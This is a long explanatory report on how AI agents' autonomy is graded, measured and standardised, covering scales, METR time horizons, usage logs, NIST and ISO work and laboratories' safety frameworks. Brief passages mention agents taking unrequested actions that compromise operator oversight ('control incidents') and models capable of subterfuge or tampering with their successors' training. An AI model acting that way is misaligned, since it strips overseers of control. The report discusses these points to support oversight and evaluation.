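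A scale for agents could be useful in the same way, even if it left out much that matters. A buyer who reads only "the user is an approver" learns that somebody has to be available to answer requests. Liu and colleagues adopted Feng and colleagues' five levels for their risk framework, which suggests that people who need a scale would often rather borrow one than write their own.

This is a good argument for one scale but a much weaker one for a dozen. SAE's levels became a common language only after the US government dropped its competing scale. Until something similar happens with agents, descriptive names are safer than numbers, and a contract that uses a level's name or number should identify the scale it comes from.

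### A single ladder or a profile

An agent's autonomy level can be a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Feng and colleagues imagine a level 5 agent that can earn money on its own and a level 4 agent that can do so after one click from its user. An assessor who tested both without a user would judge the level 4 agent safer, although the risks are similar. Feng and colleagues also describe a calculator agent that has a high autonomy level but can do little harm.

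A profile can describe an agent's properties separately and connect each to a different kind of oversight. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile, the autonomy score bears on how closely people should monitor the agent, and the efficacy score on how strong its safety measures should be. Goal complexity affects how hard it is to check that the agent is doing what people want. Generality bears on whether rules should cover one industry or all of them.

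Other proposals don't use a single ladder. The consultancy EY's *Simply explained* describes agents on six dimensions. According to *Defining AI-Native Systems*, the telecoms industry bodies 3GPP and TM Forum grade a network's autonomy separately for execution, analysis, decisions and intent, and humans keep control of intent the longest. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) gives an agent a separate level for each skill. The agent needs evidence of competence and a human's recorded permission to move up a level, but it moves down automatically when its work gets worse.

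Profiles also have drawbacks. Four scores from 0 to 5 allow 1,296 combinations, and although many would never occur, no legislator can write a rule for each. Laws tend to need a threshold, like the one between Level 2 and Level 3 in the American crash-reporting order. Each extra score also adds a judgement that people can dispute, and a vendor could advertise whichever score looked best. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call for more work on measuring their four properties consistently.

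A much simpler profile would be enough for many purposes. The shop could list what its agent may do and who approves it. For example, the agent may edit and test code on its own but needs a developer's approval to release it. A reader could use that list to work out roughly where the agent belongs on most of the scales, but couldn't reconstruct the list from a "3" or a "4". A vendor could still give a single level for people who want a quick answer, provided it also published the list and stated which settings the level describes.

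## Can an agent's autonomy be measured, or only declared?

SAE leaves manufacturers to assign driving automation levels because no complete set of tests could verify them. People who rate AI agents often rely on judgment too. In the risk framework by Liu and colleagues, the assessor selects whichever of Feng and colleagues' five levels seems most appropriate. The choice matters because level 5 alone puts the agent in the highest risk tier.

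Autonomy should be easier to measure in agents than in cars, because a tester can run a coding agent through the same repair a thousand times without endangering anyone, and software settings control much of what the agent is allowed to do alone. But according to Lassiter and Bent, most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. These measure how well an agent does a task, not how much a human had to be involved.

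### Reading the code

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (2025), Cihon, Stein and colleagues rate agents by inspecting their orchestration code, without running them. This code is the ordinary software around a language model that feeds it inputs and carries out the actions it selects. They score five attributes, two for the agent's possible impact (actions and environment) and three for human oversight.

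| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Any code it writes |
| Environment | Limited internet, memory and computing power | A container that shields the host machine | The internet and the host machine |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible, with a limit on rounds | No limit |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
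| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Cihon and colleagues tried this on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and scored ten applications that use it. Much of the scoring consists of finding particular settings, such as AutoGen's setting for human input, which can be "always", "terminate" or "never". Eight of the ten applications got the highest autonomy score for actions, and seven got the highest for human involvement, meaning their agents never consult the user.

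Three researchers scored the applications and mostly agreed, with an overall Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa was only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools that don't appear in AutoGen's settings. It was 0.47 for observability, because a log that helps a developer may be useless to an ordinary user.

Human involvement scored better, at 0.65, but the setting can be misleading. An agent set to "always" may continue after a delay if its developer has given it an automatic reply. Applications can also combine agents with different settings. Cihon and colleagues say that Dream Team and GraphRAG each have one subagent that needs a human, while the others run without one. Their scoring rules give mixed settings a middle score, yet Dream Team got the highest autonomy score for this attribute and GraphRAG the lowest.

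The pilot's most useful finding may be that most developers kept AutoGen's default oversight settings, although one application, Composio, consistently overrode the default and ran code outside the protective container. Whoever writes the defaults therefore decides a good deal about the autonomy of products that others build.

For the online shop's coding agent, an inspector could confirm that the deployment function won't run until someone approves it. The inspector could not tell from the code how the model handles an unusual fault, or whether the developer reads the changes before approving them. Cihon and colleagues leave open how to compare an agent that needs approval after every mouse click with one that needs it only after trying several search tools. They suspect the answer depends on which actions require approval.

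### Adding help until the agent succeeds

Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check but argue that it misses how the agent and the user interact. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a standby user, either a person or another AI, helps the agent on request and records the help. The tester sets a success threshold, *T*, and first runs the agent without help, which corresponds to level 5. If the agent falls short of *T*, the user starts giving approvals and refusals (level 4), then feedback (level 3), and so on down the scale. The agent's level is the one at which it first reaches *T*.

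Suppose a tester gives the shop's agent 100 repair jobs. The results below are invented.

| Help available | Jobs completed | Level, if the agent first reaches *T* here |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 5 |
| Approvals and passwords | 82 | 4 |
| Feedback as well | 93 | 3 |
| User shares the work | 97 | 2 |

The same agent is at level 3 if *T* is 90%, at level 4 if *T* is 80%, and fully autonomous if *T* is 60%. An easier set of jobs would also raise its level. Feng and colleagues offer the procedure as a sketch and don't recommend a value for *T*, so a vendor that ran its own evaluation could choose the threshold and jobs that gave the level it wanted.

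The method also measures something slightly different from what Feng and colleagues intended. They treat autonomy as a design decision, but the evaluation measures how much help the agent *needs*. Suppose the shop's agent has a weak model, accepts comments while it works, and deploys without asking anyone. It might need feedback to reach *T* and so be rated level 3. A buyer would conclude that the agent consults its user, but it would deploy its bad repairs without approval. A better model would raise the level even if the approval rules stayed the same.

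*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) separates the two more successfully. It reports the share of tasks an agent completes with at most *k* human interventions, where an intervention is an approval for an action that the security policy can't clear automatically. When *k* is zero, the agent has to finish without approvals, and when *k* is unlimited, the figure is an ordinary capability score. If the shop's agent completed 30 jobs out of 100 with no approvals, 80 with at most one and 82 with any number (again invented), a buyer could see that one approval is usually enough and more barely help. The metric assumes the human would approve every request, so it measures how often the agent needs a person, not whether that person catches mistakes.

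*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the number of mandatory human approvals divided by the number of consequential decisions. When the shop's agent repaired the checkout page, it made two edits, ran the tests twice and deployed once. If all five actions count as consequential, the rate is 1 under full approval and 0.2 under deployment approval. If only the deployment counts, the rate under deployment approval is also 1. The arithmetic is objective, but someone still has to decide which actions are consequential.

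### Why METR's time horizon is not an autonomy score

The best-known measurement of AI agents comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and times them, then runs each agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In a simple form of the curve, the chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t* is

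p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *h* is the horizon and *b* controls how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long agents can act autonomously. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The test also has no user to approve anything, so the shop's agent would have the same horizon in all three of its set-ups.

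People still use task length as a stand-in for autonomy. Cihon and colleagues' comparison of existing scales includes one based on METR's earlier work, with tasks of a few minutes near the bottom and tasks of a week or a month at the top. An agent that can do a week's work is at the highest level on that scale, even if it asks permission before every step.

Horizons have grown quickly. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in the original study. METR staff member Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

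METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

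The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate of a model's time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

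A horizon helps someone decide how much autonomy to allow by roughly indicating which jobs an agent might finish alone. But a 50% success rate is a poor reason to remove an approval step, and most of METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The November update included work requiring more judgement, such as designing new evaluations for AI models. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

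### Thirty agents rated from public information

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to rate real products from the outside. They chose 30 widely used agents from 95 candidates and recorded 45 pieces of information about each, as of the end of 2025. They relied on documentation, websites, papers and demos, and ran no experiments. They asked the companies for corrections, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

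They used Feng and colleagues' five levels and mostly arrived at ranges.

| Type of agent | Number | Typical autonomy levels |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1–3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4–5 |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 1–2 while a customer designs them, 3–5 once deployed |

A single product can span most of the scale. Staufer and colleagues put ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4. HubSpot's Breeze agents are at levels 1 to 3 during design, but can reach level 5 when a change in the customer's data triggers them. HubSpot requires approvals by default and lets customers turn them off. A range of 3 to 5 covers both an agent that regularly asks for advice and one that the user can only watch or shut down, so a buyer can learn little from it about what will happen in their own office.

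The sample also leans towards high autonomy, because the index only included agents at level 2 or above. The levels therefore describe prominent, fairly independent products, not agents in general.

Safety information was harder to find. The index has eight fields on safety, evaluation and social impact for each of the 30 agents, and 135 of these 240 fields were empty. Business workflow agents were the worst documented, with 66% of the fields missing. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information in one. Staufer and colleagues found no information about third-party testing for 23 agents. Companies may have run tests without disclosing them, but buyers can't rely on undisclosed tests.

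The index shows that people outside the vendors can apply a common scale to many products. The raters had discrepancies in only 37 of the 1,350 fields. But most of their evidence was material the vendors had published, so their agreement shows that they read the documents the same way, not that the documents were accurate. Inspecting the code would be a stronger check, but 23 of the 30 products are fully closed source.

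### What usage logs add

Logs can show which settings customers use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. One measure is how long the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat.

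Run length is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner and appears less autonomous. Run length increased smoothly across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Anthropic thinks people also came to trust the tool and gave it more ambitious work.

Approvals are closer to what a tier describes. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. On Feng and colleagues' scale, that switch could move the agent from level 1 to level 4 or higher. A label based on the default settings would be badly wrong for many sessions with experienced users.

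Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may instead be taking on harder jobs that need more input. In 17% of interruptions, the user stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which has little to do with oversight.

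The agent also often stopped on its own. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Inspecting the code can't reveal in advance how many of these pauses will occur, because the model's output determines when the agent asks.

Anthropic knows less about the agents its customers build on its models than about its own. It examined nearly a million actions by customers' agents and estimated that a human was involved in 73% of them and that only 0.8% were irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and manual checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, an error that inflates the 73% figure. But Anthropic could also miss a person who reviewed the work later in the customer's own system. A company that supplies the model may therefore be unable to tell which tier a customer's agent belongs in.

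Anthropic concludes that people allow agents less autonomy than the agents could handle. It compares the nearly five-hour horizon METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 with the longest runs in Claude Code, which lasted about 42 minutes, but warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable. A job that takes a person five hours may take the model less than one, so the gap could be much smaller than it looks.

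Anthropic also uses the findings to argue against rules that would require human approval for every action. It sells the agent, so it has an interest in that conclusion, which outsiders can't check against the original logs. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people also relied on the company's own records.

Logs can also help an assessor judge whether reviewers check what they approve. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends looking at how long people take to approve and how often they edit or reject a proposal. An assessor can also insert harmless but clearly wrong proposals, block them from taking effect, and see whether the reviewer notices. If the shop's developer approved 200 releases in a row within two seconds each, including a planted one that would have broken the checkout page, the label "deployment approval"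 would be inaccurate for the shop, even though the software requires approval.

### What an outsider can check

An outsider with enough access can check much more about an agent's tier than SAE expects anyone to check about a car's level, and the evidence they need depends on which claim they are checking.

| Claim about the shop's agent | Best evidence | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| It can't deploy without approval | Code, and attempts to bypass the approval step | Vendor |
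| It can do most repairs without help | Tests on similar repairs | Anyone who can run the agent |
| It asks before every consequential action | Tests, which can cover only some situations | Anyone who can run the agent |
| Customers keep approvals switched on | Logs | Vendor or customer |
| The developer reads what they approve | Logs and planted errors | Customer |
| The vendor will keep the approval step in future versions | The vendor's word | Vendor |

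The claim about deployment is fairly easy to verify because ordinary software enforces it. If the deployment function rejects every request without a recorded approval, it doesn't matter what the model decides. The promise to ask before every consequential action is harder to verify because it depends on the model recognising such actions, including ones that no tester thought of. SAE described the same difficulty for Level 4 cars. A thousand successful tests would make the promise more credible without proving it.

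Whether a tier can be measured depends partly on its wording. An inspector can check a rule such as "no release without a recorded approval", but "asks when necessary" lets the vendor decide when asking is necessary. Checking even the first rule requires access to the code and settings. If the vendor refuses access, a buyer can test the product and read its documentation, but has to take the vendor's word that the agent has no way to deploy without approval.

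## What are standards bodies doing about AI agents?

A standards body could set the wording of an autonomy tier and the evidence a vendor must show to claim it. As of December 2026, no major standards body appears to have published an autonomy scale written for AI agents. ISO and IEC published general levels of automation in 2022, but these fit agents only roughly. NIST has concentrated on agents' security and identity, and the European committees are behind on their standards for the AI Act.

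### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST wants agents to be secure, able to work with one another and widely adopted, according to its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is in charge of the initiative. ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes CAISI as the government's main contact point for companies that want help testing commercial AI systems.

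The initiative has three pillars, which NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes in more detail.

- *Industry-led standards.* NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines for industry to build on. It also promotes American leadership in international standards bodies.
- *Open protocols.* NIST looks for obstacles that stop different companies' agents from working together, while the National Science Foundation funds open-source projects.
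- *Research on security and identity.* NIST studies how an agent can prove what it is and whom it is acting for. It also develops security evaluations.

None of these tasks covers autonomy levels. The closest thing to a label is the plan to use security evaluations for "consumer comparison", which would let buyers compare how well agents resist attack but not how independently they act.

NIST asked for public comments on measuring and improving the security of agents, due by 9 March, and on a concept paper about agents' identity and authorisation, due by 2 April. CAISI planned to hold listening sessions from April on what was holding back adoption in particular sectors. By May it had a project on agents in healthcare, finance and education, according to GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026).

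The identity work has continued on NIST's blog, with Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) in August and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) in October. Identity matters for checking an agent's autonomy tier. If the online shop says that a developer approves every release, an auditor needs to know that the approval came from the developer and not from another agent using the developer's account.

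In October 2026, NIST and two security agencies also published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which gives ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of agents. "Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI, as Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, and CAISI has become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

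NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the operator's oversight or limits on its task. If the shop's agent released a fix without asking, that could be a control incident if the shop required approval for deployments, but would otherwise be ordinary work. An investigator would therefore need a record of the limits the shop had set, and a tier number would be a poor substitute.

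None of the ten practices involves grading agents by autonomy, but the three agencies intend them mainly for organisations that run highly capable agents on long tasks "with limited human supervision". A company whose engineers check on an agent twice a day has to decide for itself whether that counts as limited supervision.

### ISO's seven levels of automation

The closest thing to an official scale is in ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 standard on AI concepts and terminology. One of its tables sorts automated systems into seven levels, and most of the names match SAE's.

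| Level | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | The operator fully controls the system |
| 1 | Assistance | The system assists the operator |
| 2 | Partial automation | Some functions run automatically, but someone outside the system stays in control |
| 3 | Conditional automation | The system does a specific job, and someone is ready to take over |
| 4 | High automation | The system does parts of its mission without outside intervention |
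| 5 | Full automation | The system does its whole mission without outside intervention |
| 6 | Autonomy | The system can change its own goals or intended use without outside oversight |

The shop's coding agent would probably be at level 2 with full approval, level 4 with deployment approval and level 5 with no approval. That order is sensible, but level 4 includes agents with very different risks. An agent that edits alone but asks before releasing does "parts of its mission" without intervention. So does an agent that asks before editing but releases alone, and it could do much more damage. ISO/IEC 22989 is a vocabulary, so it has no procedure for assigning a product to a level or checking the assignment.

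ISO reserves the word "autonomy" for level 6, while nearly everyone who writes about agents uses it for the whole range. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses "full autonomy" to mean ISO's level 5 and dismisses the idea of a system that changes its own goals as "the domain of science fiction". That seems too confident, given that three US agencies wrote guidance six months later for agents that exceed the limits of their task. Exceeding a limit isn't the same as choosing a new goal, but an operator may struggle to tell which is happening at the time.

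ISO and IEC write their AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42. It had 61 active projects in September 2025, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), but agents appeared only in its plans for future work. Its group on data expected to look at data management for agents within 12 months, and its group on uses of AI planned to identify possible projects on agents within 36 months.

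SC 42's parent committee met in São Paulo in May 2026. The main outcomes listed by ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) include a group to coordinate work on the metaverse and another on computers modelled on the brain, but none concerns agents. The committee did start a survey of its members about future work, which ran until late August.

SC 42 agreed in 2021 to hold a ballot on a project about the controllability of automated AI systems, and in 2023 to hold one on guidance for human oversight. It has also prepared for certification, and in July 2025 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages its AI, so a vendor could hold one and still sell an agent with a misleading autonomy label.

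In September 2025, IEEE, a professional association of engineers, approved work on a *Standard for Framework and Technical Requirements of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), which is still in development. IEEE's short description lists a technical framework and requirements for commercial use, but not autonomy levels.

### European standards for the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers systems that operate with "varying levels of autonomy", but it doesn't number the levels or define agents. Companies are supposed to get the practical detail from harmonised standards, which the European Commission has asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write. Using these standards is voluntary. But once the Commission has accepted a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act, so most companies will have a strong reason to follow it.

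Several of the drafts bear on autonomy. Nannini and colleagues report that the risk management draft requires a company to consider a system's level of autonomy when it looks for risks. Another draft covers logging and human oversight. The cybersecurity draft flags open-ended code execution as a risk, and much of what a coding agent does fits that description. But most of the duties behind these drafts apply only to high-risk systems, such as an agent that screens job applicants. The shop's coding agent probably isn't high-risk.

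Nannini and colleagues report that by early 2026, only the standard on quality management had completed its public enquiry, when outsiders can read and comment on a draft. Six other main standards were still confidential working drafts. To save time, CEN and CENELEC allowed six of the most delayed drafts to go straight to publication after a positive enquiry vote. They aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026.

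The standards may not help much with agents even if they are finished on time. Nannini and colleagues point out that security researchers produced detailed lists of attacks on agents only after the cybersecurity standard was drafted, so the working documents don't yet reflect them. They also cite the Future Society, a nonprofit, which predicts that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". The European AI Office, which helps enforce the Act, had published no guidance specifically on agents.

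Smith, one of the paper's authors, has edited AI standards for SC 42, so these criticisms come from someone who understands the process. The paper recommends worrying less about classifying an agent and starting with a complete inventory of what it does, which data and systems it touches, and whom it affects. A company with that inventory would have most of what it needs to work out a tier if a regulator or customer asked for one.

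### Guidance from Singapore, the OECD and Berkeley

Singapore moved faster by publishing guidance instead of a technical standard. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority issued a voluntary governance framework for agents in January 2026. The agency advises companies to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before deploying it, and to define when a person must approve an action. The shop could follow this advice by writing down that a developer approves every release, without choosing a numbered tier.

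In February 2026, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, proposed sorting agents by autonomy, adaptiveness, domain and scale of impact. This resembles Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile more than a single autonomy scale. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, drafted a risk-management profile for agents that builds on NIST's AI framework and borrows an existing autonomy scale. NIST has not adopted the Berkeley profile.

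The Berkeley draft shows how a scale might become official without a committee designing it. If enough guidance documents borrow the same scale, as Liu and colleagues borrowed Feng and colleagues' levels, a standards body may eventually find it easier to adopt that scale than to write its own. SAE did much the same with the German driving levels.

### From proposal to vote

A project in SC 42 begins with a proposal form and an outline. In October 2024, for example, the committee asked for a twelve-week ballot on a proposed standard for describing machine-learning models and supported a named editor for it (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). If enough countries vote yes and promise to send experts, a working group writes drafts and the wider committee comments on them.

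The committee is supposed to reach consensus before the national members vote on a full draft. ISO defines consensus as no important interest group keeping up its opposition on a substantial issue, so not everyone has to agree. Each country then has one vote, and the draft passes if two thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

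ISO (2026) set deadlines of 18, 24 or 36 months for projects proposed from July 2026. Committees can extend deadlines, and SC 42 has done so. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* (2024) lists a revised quality model for AI systems that moved from a 24-month track to a 36-month one, and a standard on digital nudging that moved from 18 months to 36. In April 2024, SC 42 also changed the target dates for an amendment to ISO/IEC 22989.

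Actual durations can be worked out from the meeting records of ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) and the publication dates in SC 42's business plan.

| Subject of the standard | Committee agreed to hold the first ballot | Publication | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining machine-learning models | October 2020 | September 2025 | 4 years 11 months |
| Treating unwanted bias | October 2021 | October 2024 | 3 years |
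| Assessing an AI system's impact | April 2022 | May 2025 | 3 years 1 month |
| Auditing AI management systems | Autumn 2022 | July 2025 | About 2 years 9 months |

AI agents change much faster. The length of the software tasks they can finish would grow roughly a thousandfold in three years at the doubling time Faisal reported, about 3.6 months. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but a committee that starts work on agents today can't know what kind of agent its standard will describe. Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's work on AI standards policy, said in May 2026 that the standards community had "barely got our hands around" how to evaluate earlier machine-learning systems, GovCIO Media reported.

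The delay matters less for an autonomy scale than for most standards. A rule such as "a human approves every release" means the same thing whether the agent can do an hour's work or a month's. ISO wrote its seven levels before today's agents existed, and they still roughly fit the shop's three set-ups. A list of dangerous actions or known attacks goes out of date much sooner, as the European cybersecurity draft shows.

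A scale can also be quick to write. SAE published the first edition of its scale about six months after the English version of the German study it drew on. Agreeing on the tests and records that a vendor must produce would take longer, but for agents it would do the most to make a label trustworthy.

### Are the committees independent of vendors?

In September 2025, SC 42 had 49 participating countries, 26 observer countries and more than 800 experts. About 250 people attend its main meetings. The chair is from the United States, and the heads of its five main working groups come from Ireland, the United States, Japan and China. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 lists these officers by country but not by employer. The list shows that no single country runs the committee, but not how many of its experts work for AI companies. Readers of J3016 similarly can't tell how many of its drafters worked for carmakers.

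Critics say that industry captures such committees, so that they come to serve the companies whose products they are supposed to describe. A company can gain influence without a vote by paying employees to attend meetings, write drafts and join several national delegations. A consumer group or a small firm would struggle to follow even a few of the 61 projects. In 2024 the committee itself said that involving consumer and social groups was a challenge. It has since gained more member countries and a project proposed by the OECD, but it expects broadening participation to remain a problem.

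Working on a draft also gives a company early knowledge of what a standard will require. The experts who write the European standards can read the confidential texts, while a small agent vendor outside the committees has to guess. Pillsbury (2026), an American law firm, presented this kind of advantage as a reason to take part in NIST's initiative, advising that institutions that engage early may help shape the standards before they affect purchasing rules and supervision.

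NIST says it wants "industry-led" standards, and one of its aims is the wide adoption of agents. A body with that aim might hesitate to define a tier that would put buyers off, even if the tier were accurate.

The best argument for involving industry is that vendors know things nobody else does. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, said at the same event as Dunietz that developers may not know every use of their systems but probably know how to measure them better than many of the organisations that deploy them. She also said that technical discussions had made it hard to involve a wider range of professionals. A committee might adopt a rule that no inspector could test, such as "asks when necessary", either because it has no vendors to point out the problem or because it is made up of vendors who prefer rules that can't be tested.

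The voting rules limit any single firm's influence. OpenAI or Google would have to persuade delegations from many countries, and several of those might include a rival's employees. The rules protect much less against an interest that all vendors share. Rival AI companies would probably disagree about where to draw the line between two tiers, but they could easily agree that each company should assign its own products to tiers, as carmakers do with levels under J3016.

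But "industry" includes buyers as well as sellers. A bank or hospital that deploys agents wants an accurate label because it must deal with the damage if an agent does more than its label suggests. NIST's sessions with healthcare, finance and education could bring in companies with this interest. A committee made up mostly of businesses might therefore write a fair scale if enough of them were customers. To judge whether the scale was fair, outsiders would need to know who employs the members. SC 42 could add that information to its list of officers without changing its voting rules.

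## How do AI laboratories define their own capability tiers?

AI laboratories defined their own tiers without waiting for standards committees. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such documents, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The tiers in these documents are thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Each company generally writes its own thresholds, tests its own models against them and decides how to respond to the results.

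### From threshold to safeguard

A safety framework connects a threshold to an evaluation, a decision and a safeguard. OpenAI went through all four steps with its Astra model in the summer of 2026.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of danger it tracks. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It is also Critical if, given only a goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets.

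OpenAI begins the evaluation with automated tests. It sets a score for each test in advance, and a model that reaches the score may have crossed the threshold. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", such as a trial by human experts or an outside evaluator. It treats every result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because better tools or prompts may later improve its performance.

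The decision starts with the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders that reviews a report on the tests along with other evidence and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject those recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. After more tests, it placed the model at that level on 1 September, the first time it had done so for any model, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

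OpenAI says it will not release a model at its High capability level until it has reduced the risk sufficiently. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve. Because OpenAI writes that specification itself, it can end the halt without anyone else's agreement.

### One model in many products

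These tiers sort models by dangerous capability, unlike agent scales, which sort products by human involvement. If the model behind the online shop's coding agent is rated High for cybersecurity, it stays High when the shop adds an approval step before deployment. OpenAI deliberately leaves such settings out of its tests. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from it.

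Capability tiers are little help to someone buying an agent. A buyer who learns that a model is rated High for cybersecurity still doesn't know whether an agent built on it will ask for approval before releasing code.

Capability and autonomy overlap most where an ability is dangerous because no human needs to take part. OpenAI's Critical levels for biology and cybersecurity both cover work that a model completes without human intervention. OpenAI also watches Long-range Autonomy, a model's ability to carry out a series of actions long enough to cause severe harm "without being directed by a human".

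The other meeting point is AI research, where a laboratory that lets a model design and run experiments gives it a great deal of autonomy and a chance to affect how the next model turns out. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for this situation that depends on use as well as ability. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". A model might meet that description inside Anthropic, where it could tamper with the training of its successors, but not in the shop, where it repairs a checkout page.

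One of Anthropic's reporting duties comes even closer to an autonomy tier. Every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report on its models, which must cover any unreleased model that Anthropic uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". This internal use roughly matches the top level of Feng and colleagues' scale.

The frameworks also cover permissions, but they treat them as safeguards. OpenAI lists several arguments it could make that a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its makers did not intend) will not cause severe harm. One is that the system's design and restricted permissions make the model unable to cause such harm. Restricting permissions therefore can't lower a model's tier, but it can help justify releasing the model.

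### The thresholds in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI that accelerates AI research, because such a model could bring every other danger closer before safeguards were ready. Anthropic says version 3.4 of its policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current on 2 December. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, from 17 April. OpenAI's version 2 dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was on the way, but OpenAI does not appear to have published one.

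| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-research trigger | Models could "fully substitute for" all its researchers and research engineers, or AI causes "double the rate of progress" | High: as useful as "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" for every researcher. Critical: "fully automated AI R&D" | Critical capability levels for machine-learning research |
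| Autonomy trigger | "Autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge", with heavy reliance and sensitive access | Long-range Autonomy, which has no High or Critical level | Misalignment, in the same domain as machine-learning research |
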